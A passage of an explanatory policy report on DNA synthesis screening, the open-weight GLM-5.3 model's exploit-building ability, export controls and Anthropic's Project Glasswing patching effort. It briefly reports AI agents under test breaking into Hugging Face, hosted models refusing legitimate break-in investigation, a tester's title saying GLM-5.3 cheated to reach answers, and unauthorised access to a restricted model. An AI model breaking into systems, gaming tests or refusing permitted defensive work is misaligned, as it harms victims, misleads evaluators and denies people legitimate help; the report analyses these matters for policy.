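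A future president could replace the policy, as Trump replaced the framework. A law would last longer and could cover private customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, is also pending. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

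#### Britain and the European Union

Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 and covers both suppliers and users. Suppliers should verify every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. In a later policy paper, the UK government called the guidance voluntary and said wider access to synthetic DNA could bring "a small increase" in risk. But by August 2026, The Star reported, ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to check their customers and report suspicious requests.

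The proposed EU law would go further than either country's current rules. It would make screening compulsory for businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever pays for the research, and would also cover benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt it in 2027.

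No binding standard applies worldwide, but a country with a large market can influence foreign suppliers. American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded customers must meet the American standard. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The other half would still depend on other governments and on voluntary screening.

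### Test data for vetted researchers

AI tools for designing proteins create a newer problem for screening software that looks for familiar sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that such software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They worked with the software's developers to improve it before publication, but the improved versions still missed some.

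Other developers needed the researchers' data to test their own software, but the same data could have helped someone evade that software. The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit launched in 2024 that also offers free screening software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by risk, so someone who needs only a summary doesn't receive the most sensitive files.

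Nobody could set up this kind of managed access for the bird flu papers in 2012. It was easier here because relatively few people develop or test screening software. The researchers also arranged it before they published, and the plan allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer sensitive. IBBIS, as a third party, has less reason than the researchers to favour their friends or keep the data from their critics. But an approved user could still leak a file, and a skilled group might produce similar data with its own design tools.

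### Why the DNA is easier to control

Anyone can copy the smallpox genome without asking a company, but each piece of synthetic DNA needs chemicals, equipment and somebody to make it. A supplier sees the order before shipping and can refuse it, even if the customer downloaded the sequence 20 years ago. Screening can therefore begin after a sequence has spread, and each improvement applies to all later orders. Screening lowers the factor *a*, the share of ill-intentioned holders who can use what they have, without reducing the number of copies.

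Governments can inspect and fine DNA suppliers because they have a known address and a business to protect. Controlling access to computing power is less effective for AI models that run on hardware many people already own. A DNA order also reveals more about its purpose than a chip rental does, because the order specifies the sequence to be made, while a rented chip can run any program.

These advantages shrink as synthesis becomes cheaper and moves from a few companies to machines in ordinary laboratories. A machine that needs permission for each job preserves the chokepoint, but one that works offline removes it. Better design tools would also weaken screening if they produced harmful proteins that resembled nothing in the databases. Google DeepMind has developed a way to mark AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise them, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents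 this as an aid to screening. Suppliers could look more closely at orders with the mark, but it can't help with designs from tools that don't add one.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic or one that began with a pathogen obtained without ordering DNA.

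## GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that can build exploits

In 2017, a criminal who wanted an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue had to find an expert to write one or wait for a leak. On 25 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a language model that can find flaws in software and build exploits for them on its own. The IT company noze reports in *GLM-5.3*, its analysis of the release, that by 2 September people had downloaded the model 94,403 times from Hugging Face, and a smaller version called Flash 441,348 times. Anyone with a copy can use it without a company's approval, whereas a DNA supplier can refuse an order for part of the smallpox genome.

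### Eleven days of restricted access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai wanted about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that verified users could also apply for the most sensitive functions under this "trusted access" programme. Z.ai released the weights after 11 days, three days before its own deadline.

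This was managed access for a limited time. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using their best models for building exploits, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their requirement is permanent.

The 11-day head start let partners search their own software before attackers had the same tool, but it left little time for fixes. A partner that found a flaw on the first day still had to write a patch, test it and get it onto customers' machines. WannaCry infected many computers that were still unpatched 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. Any safeguards Z.ai added during the delay would last only until someone with a copy removed them by fine-tuning. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

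Z.ai may not have planned for a model this capable. According to its description of the model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* (2026), cyber capability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true, but where the skill came from matters for future models. A developer can leave out deliberate practice, but if general training in programming produces the same skill, the developer can't remove it without making the model worse at programming.

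### What the licence requires

The licence forbids almost nothing. It follows the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, but adds one condition. A business that lets others run or fine-tune the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion a year. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Companies are exempt if they build the model into particular features of a product or only pass requests on to another host. Flash comes under the MIT licence without this condition.

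The review clause gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies but doesn't affect a criminal with a private copy or an account at a smaller host. A clause against hacking would have added little, since breaking into other people's computers is already a crime.

### Z.ai's own tests

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai compared both models with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which people can use only through those companies' servers.

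| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws, share of 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: building exploits, tasks solved out of 869 in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: how far the model gets with an exploit, average score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

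GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than one percentage point. Chance alone can shift a score by about that much in a single run of 1,507 tasks, so the three newer models are effectively level at finding known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored lower at building exploits, solving only about half as many ExploitGym tasks as the American models, though more than three times as many as GLM-5.2. noze notes that Z.ai lists running only its own model and two Chinese rivals on ExploitGym, so the American scores must come from other tests, possibly under different conditions.

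Z.ai calculates the "2 hours" from the amount of text a model writes, not from clock time. It converts the text to hours at each model's usual speed, which is 115 tokens (word fragments) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai's wording suggests that the faster model gets more tokens, so two hours would allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 and Kimi K3 288,000. noze instead reads it as giving each model the same number.

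The amount each model can write in the time allowed makes a big difference to the comparison. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, while Kimi K3 solved 36. Kimi K3 solved 70 when it had six hours, enough time to write roughly as much as GLM-5.3 could in two.

Z.ai had an obvious interest in high scores. Its shares rose more than 2,000 percent between its January listing in Hong Kong and late June, KrASIA reports, although they fell 3.6 percent on the day it announced GLM-5.3. But the company published enough about its methods for others to repeat or dispute the tests.

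### What outside testers found

On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote that finding in Anthropic's own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September. They compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and find that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits by itself. They think its release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it can help defenders too.

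The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a way in, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It completed three of the 13 at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Completing an attack once doesn't show that the model is reliable, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

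Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the program's code, which can help it notice what somebody has changed. When a flaw has been in a program from the start, there is no clean version to remember, so tests like this may overstate how well the model finds new flaws.

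Comparing two versions of a program nevertheless helps an attacker study a patch. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could make such comparisons with recent Firefox fixes.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had described the improvement in similar terms.

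The built-in safeguards were weak in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and in an evaluation of GLM-5.2 covered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Several of these testers have something to gain. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which look safer by comparison if an open rival looks dangerous. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs US export controls, and Irregular has tested models for closed developers. Z.ai wants customers to believe that its model is capable and safe enough to publish. Despite their different interests, these testers agree that GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits than earlier open models. There is less reason to trust Anthropic on how much this helps criminals, because that depends on what criminals could already do.

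### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 at 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

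The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks. The easiest could be done by someone like a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest were meant for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

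The longer figure comes from simulated company networks that the model had to break into without help. One has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so attacking a well-defended company would be harder. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tests and may have slightly underestimated them.

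GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on one of these networks cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 21 with GLM-5.2.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from cyber tests. The two organisations used different tests on different models, so this doesn't mean that the gap widened over the summer. The lag does seem longer for hacking than for AI in general. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

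On Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview when it was released. Its lag of six to seven months put it level with models from late January or February, and Mythos Preview came out in April. AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Anthropic describes both models as able to build complete exploits, but they can still differ in how often they succeed.

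AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before an equally good open model is released. A large software company can use four months well, but a small hospital benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and somebody installs the updates.

### When hosted models refused to help

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards kept American models from helping.

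Someone investigating a break-in needs to ask what a piece of attack code does and how it got past the defences. Attackers ask much the same questions, and a hosted model often can't distinguish investigators from attackers. Running a model on the investigator's own servers keeps the stolen passwords and customer files in the evidence from going to another company. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with the provider being unable to change or withdraw the model halfway through a project.

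Developers of closed models could avoid many such refusals by vetting defenders in advance and giving them access with fewer restrictions. This would help a security company that handles break-ins every week more than an organisation that has its first break-in before it has applied for access.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code. It claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, some of them in the Linux kernel. Finding a flaw makes users safer only after someone has fixed it and the fix has reached them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may not have time to handle many reports at once.

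### What governments and companies could still do

The risk framework that Z.ai helped write acknowledges that a developer can never close an open model again. Several measures are still available, but most affect the next model more than the copies people already have.

| Measure | Effect on existing copies | Effect on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites delete the weights | Casual users find fewer copies | Little |
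| Cloud companies refuse to run the model | Users need their own hardware or must rent chips | Developers earn less from open models |
| Governments and businesses ban it at work | None on attackers | Developers earn less from open models |
| Export controls on chips | Some holders can run fewer attacks at once | Training is slower or costs more |
| Closed developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers | None | Rivals may improve more slowly |
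| Governments review models before release | None | A government can delay or stop releases in its own country |

#### Hosting and business use

Hugging Face could delete GLM-5.3, but its page for the model showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. A US order also would not bind a hosting site in China.

GLM-5.3 is so large that most people need a cloud company to run it for them, which gives those companies more influence over how it is used. The model has 753 billion weights, and even a version compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 380 gigabytes, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. A company that runs the model can keep records and ban customers who attack others. If every reputable company stopped offering it, some users would give up, but others would rent chips and run it themselves or turn to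 hosts that keep no records. Requiring hosts to monitor the model's users might therefore prevent more harm than banning them from hosting it.

The model's size is a temporary obstacle. Puri found that the size of model needed for a given score on general benchmarks falls tenfold each year. If the same were true of hacking skill, a model with 75 billion weights would match GLM-5.3 at hacking in the second half of 2027. Compressed the same way, it would take up 38 gigabytes, which some home computers can already hold.

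In May a US House inquiry began to examine the use of Chinese models near critical infrastructure and named Zhipu, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5*. One worry is that Chinese law can force a company to hand over data that customers send to its cloud service. A business avoids this problem if it runs the weights on its own servers, though it may still worry about hidden faults in the model. A ban on business use would not stop attackers, and a broad one would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 in its investigation.

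#### Export controls and chips

A government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, in the United States or abroad, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

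No such order could switch off GLM-5.3. US export rules generally don't cover information that is already freely available, and a Chinese company made the model. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious candidate for control once copies of the model have spread. Someone with eight suitable chips can run far fewer attacks at once than someone with 800, so a shortage of chips limits the scale of misuse. It doesn't prevent misuse, since one working exploit can be enough to cause harm. Export controls also may not cover someone who rents chips for an afternoon, because renting doesn't require exporting them.

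Chip controls may slow the next model more than they limit GLM-5.3, but the effect is hard to measure. The United States put Zhipu (Z.ai) on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and 19 months later the company released the strongest open-weight model for hacking. It might have done so sooner with more American chips. Z.ai made all of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 without training a new base model, so a limit aimed only at the largest training runs could miss this kind of progress. According to noze, Z.ai also published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend chips the day it was released, which makes users less dependent on Nvidia.

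#### Slowing the next model

Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. A closed developer can make this harder by banning accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions and by hiding its model's intermediate reasoning. But a patient rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and the answers it has already collected are as hard to take back as any other file. Developers that rely more on their own training exercises also have less need for a rival's answers.

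Reviewing models before release would be the most direct control, but only a government with authority over the developer could require it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. The administration could stop an American company from publishing weights, but only the Chinese government could stop Z.ai. An American rule might leave users who want open weights with only Chinese models.

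A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare, mainly by tightening security in public and private systems, for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The column is right about existing copies, but it gives too little weight to delay. Defenders need time to fix their systems, so a measure that holds back the next open model by six months can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

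### "Black October"

In October 2026 software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. He describes the wave as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He also cites press reports that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft worth billions of dollars. Lambert gives little weight to the Binance case because thieves robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

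The number of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't measure the number of attacks. It rises when attackers find more flaws, but also when defenders look harder, and defenders had much better tools in 2026 than a year earlier. If defenders found most of the October flaws, the wave of disclosures was partly good news, although every fix opened a patch gap.

The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about two months, but it fits several closed models just as well. A published description of a flaw usually doesn't show which model found it, or whether any did.

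Connecting an attack with a particular model is also difficult, because provenance tests don't work on an exploit alone. Investigators would need evidence such as a seized computer with the model and its instructions still on it, or records from a company that hosted the model. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers can't have used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights.

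Few attacks can therefore be confidently tied to GLM-5.3, however often criminals use it. As with LLaMA, a lack of reports is mainly evidence that no conspicuous disaster has happened.

### Whether the world could have coped with an open Mythos

Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who has built open models and argues for them in his newsletter. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that the model had reached the capability level that made people fear Mythos Preview in April, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself. He expected more break-ins in that case, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger.

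Critics objected that those who warned about Mythos had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert looked for examples and found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe", which a quiet month or two can't disprove. Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable in predicting chaos from a flood of new exploits. Lambert also argued that how the public and the government heard these warnings mattered as much as their exact wording.

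By 30 October Lambert was less sure. He largely stood by the argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He thought that the chaos so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital services, and that this could change.

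He still had a good point that an exploit can do only so much by itself. In the Firefox experiment, the victim had to visit a website the attacker had prepared. A criminal has to build the site, attract visitors, and turn the stolen files into money without getting caught. If those steps limit the number of crimes, a better supply of exploits adds less harm than one might expect.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, starts from a similar picture of cybercrime but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that no single task holds most criminals back. But a private AI agent can help with many of their tasks, from breaking in to moving through the victim's network, and one person could supervise a team of such agents. A model that is merely good at each step could then matter more than one that is excellent at finding flaws, especially if nobody can monitor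 its use. Saxe was writing about GLM-5.2, which is worse at building exploits than GLM-5.3.

Two months is also too short a test. The EternalBlue leak seemed to have little effect for four weeks, until WannaCry, and NotPetya followed 74 days after the leak. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for 66 days when Lambert published his second thoughts. Attackers who start with a model instead of a finished exploit may need longer, because they still have to choose targets and learn to use the model.

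His comparison with April has another weakness. If Epoch AI's index is right, GLM-5.3 was probably not as good as Mythos Preview. It also arrived after trusted defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Releasing Mythos Preview openly in April would have given attackers a stronger model before defenders had done any of that work. The world may have coped with GLM-5.3 in August partly because Anthropic had kept Mythos closed.

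## Patching software before attackers use its flaws

Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and build exploits for them largely on its own. Anthropic kept the model closed and, on 7 April 2026, offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. This is an example of *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up protective work so that a hazardous artifact does less harm when somebody uses it.

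The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. AI has also shortened the time an attacker needs to turn a published fix into an exploit.

### Why defenders got the model first

The idea is older than Mythos. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands for defensive, but also decentralised and differential. Buterin wanted people to speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He did not want to rely on one government or company to protect everybody, because it could abuse that position.

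Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. At first, only a few companies can afford to build a model with a given dangerous ability. Costs then fall until many people can have the same ability, and the buffer is the time in between. Toner thought that stopping the spread for good would require very intrusive controls, and that society should use the buffer to prepare.

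Anthropic reasoned similarly when it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026). It expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, it invited about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

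Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 140 days after Glasswing began, though that model was probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. People who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before they publish it. A maker who learned of a flaw after 27 May was therefore still within that deadline when the weights came out.

Glasswing is also more centralised than Buterin's version of the idea, because one company, Anthropic, decided who could defend themselves first. Anthropic had practical reasons for starting with large software makers. One repair to Linux protects a huge number of computers, and every additional user might misuse the model or let somebody else gain access.

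### The uninvited users

A few people in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg account retold in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed where the model was by combining one member's access as an Anthropic contractor with leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it was still using the model about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

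The group used a model on someone else's servers, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the group out, but only after noticing it, and the group apparently went unnoticed for two weeks.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a breach was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in. A spy agency could recruit a contractor, but this incident is not evidence that one did.

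A small breach is less likely to ruin a temporary head start than a permanent secret. Glasswing would still have worked if a few curious people had gained access, as long as most serious attackers had to wait, but it would have failed if someone had copied and posted the weights.

In October Anthropic opened its best models to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results from a test with 50 hacking tasks. At the lowest level, meant for purely defensive work, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 of the tasks. At the middle level, meant for people with permission to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as without safeguards. Safety at the middle level therefore depends mainly on how well Anthropic checks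 its customers and monitors what they do.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

Mythos Preview found some flaws that people had missed for decades. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Six weeks after launch, the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

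Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had some of the best results. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla was well placed to do this because it has its own engineers, controls the code and can send updates to users automatically.

By October the total was much larger. The Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and The Hacker News quotes Anthropic's guess that the true impact is at least five times higher. That guess could be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most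 likely to answer. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws the partners fixed.

The open-source figures are easier to check. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models find in such software and that it reports to *maintainers*, the people, often volunteers, who look after a project's code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number of reports and patches in May.

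| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day between those dates, while Anthropic reported about 21. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

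Anthropic also warns that the patches on its dashboard may not have been widely installed, and it does not count installations.

#### How good the reports were

Security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer has decided not to fix. The share therefore measures how often the models are right, but overstates how many separate problems need fixing.

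Patrick Garrity, a researcher who has tracked the project since April, is much less impressed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the dashboard's detailed list. That is about a third of the headline figure of 629, and it is unclear why the two differ. The number of duplicates in the list had also jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own models reported twice, so the jump mostly shows that the earlier totals were too high. Garrity instead took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

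Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws he could credit to Anthropic. He thinks this undermines the claim that such discoveries are dangerous. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it has an interest in the question.

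Human review has been the main obstacle. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The company launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and do the checking themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all of them.

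This moves the work of checking from paid experts to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and assessed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. Programmers have searched curl for flaws for many years, so it may have fewer left than most projects, which would make a larger share of its reports false alarms.

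In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each report it plans to send, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the report. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery after the fact, but it doesn't help anyone judge how serious the unpublished flaws are.

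### From discovery to an installed patch

Several people must each act before a software flaw does less harm. The figures for Firefox and Windows come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026).

| Step | Who does it | How fast it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the possible flaw | An AI model | About 38,000 in open-source projects in a year |
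| Check that it is real | Security firms or maintainers | Firms had reviewed about 6,400 |
| Write and test a fix | The software's maker or maintainer | Two weeks on average for serious flaws |
| Release the fix to users | The same | A median of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes |
| Install it | Users and IT departments | Seven days to offer an update to 90% of computers in a well-managed Windows network |

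The two-week average for writing a fix probably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. When Anthropic gave that figure in May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers repairing their own software, whereas an outsider who finds an open-source flaw has to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

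Large organisations often delay updates on purpose, installing a patch on a few machines first in case it breaks something. In the Windows example, users could put off restarting their computers until day 11, when the system forced them to. A hospital may have to wait much longer before it can switch off a machine.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Attackers can identify a flaw by comparing the code before and after it is fixed. Many open-source projects publish each code change as soon as a programmer makes it, days or weeks before users receive the next version. Security specialists call a flaw an *N-day* once it is public, where N is the number of days since it became known.

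Working out how to exploit a software flaw used to take an expert days or weeks. In a 2020 Mandiant study of 25 flaws, attackers needed at least a month to exploit 16 of them. Most defenders planned their updates around delays of that length.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI shortens the work of turning published fixes into exploits. They gave several Anthropic models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Users would have waited another 18 days for the version of Firefox containing the first fix. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, built two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

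They then repeated the test with 21 fixes for the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview still built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one. Microsoft based its ratings on what human attackers could do.

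These exploits are not complete attacks. The Firefox test used one part of the browser without the protections around it, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the victim's computer. An attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in showing how capable they are, but it also included its publicly available models, which makes the results less flattering.

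#### The GitLab flaw

Attackers were about as fast with a real flaw in August 2026. On 17 August GitLab released a fix for a critical flaw that let anyone delete or change public projects without logging in. The security company WatchTowr reproduced the flaw within minutes from GitLab's notice and the patch alone, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. About two days after the disclosure, somebody tried to use it against WatchTowr's decoy servers.

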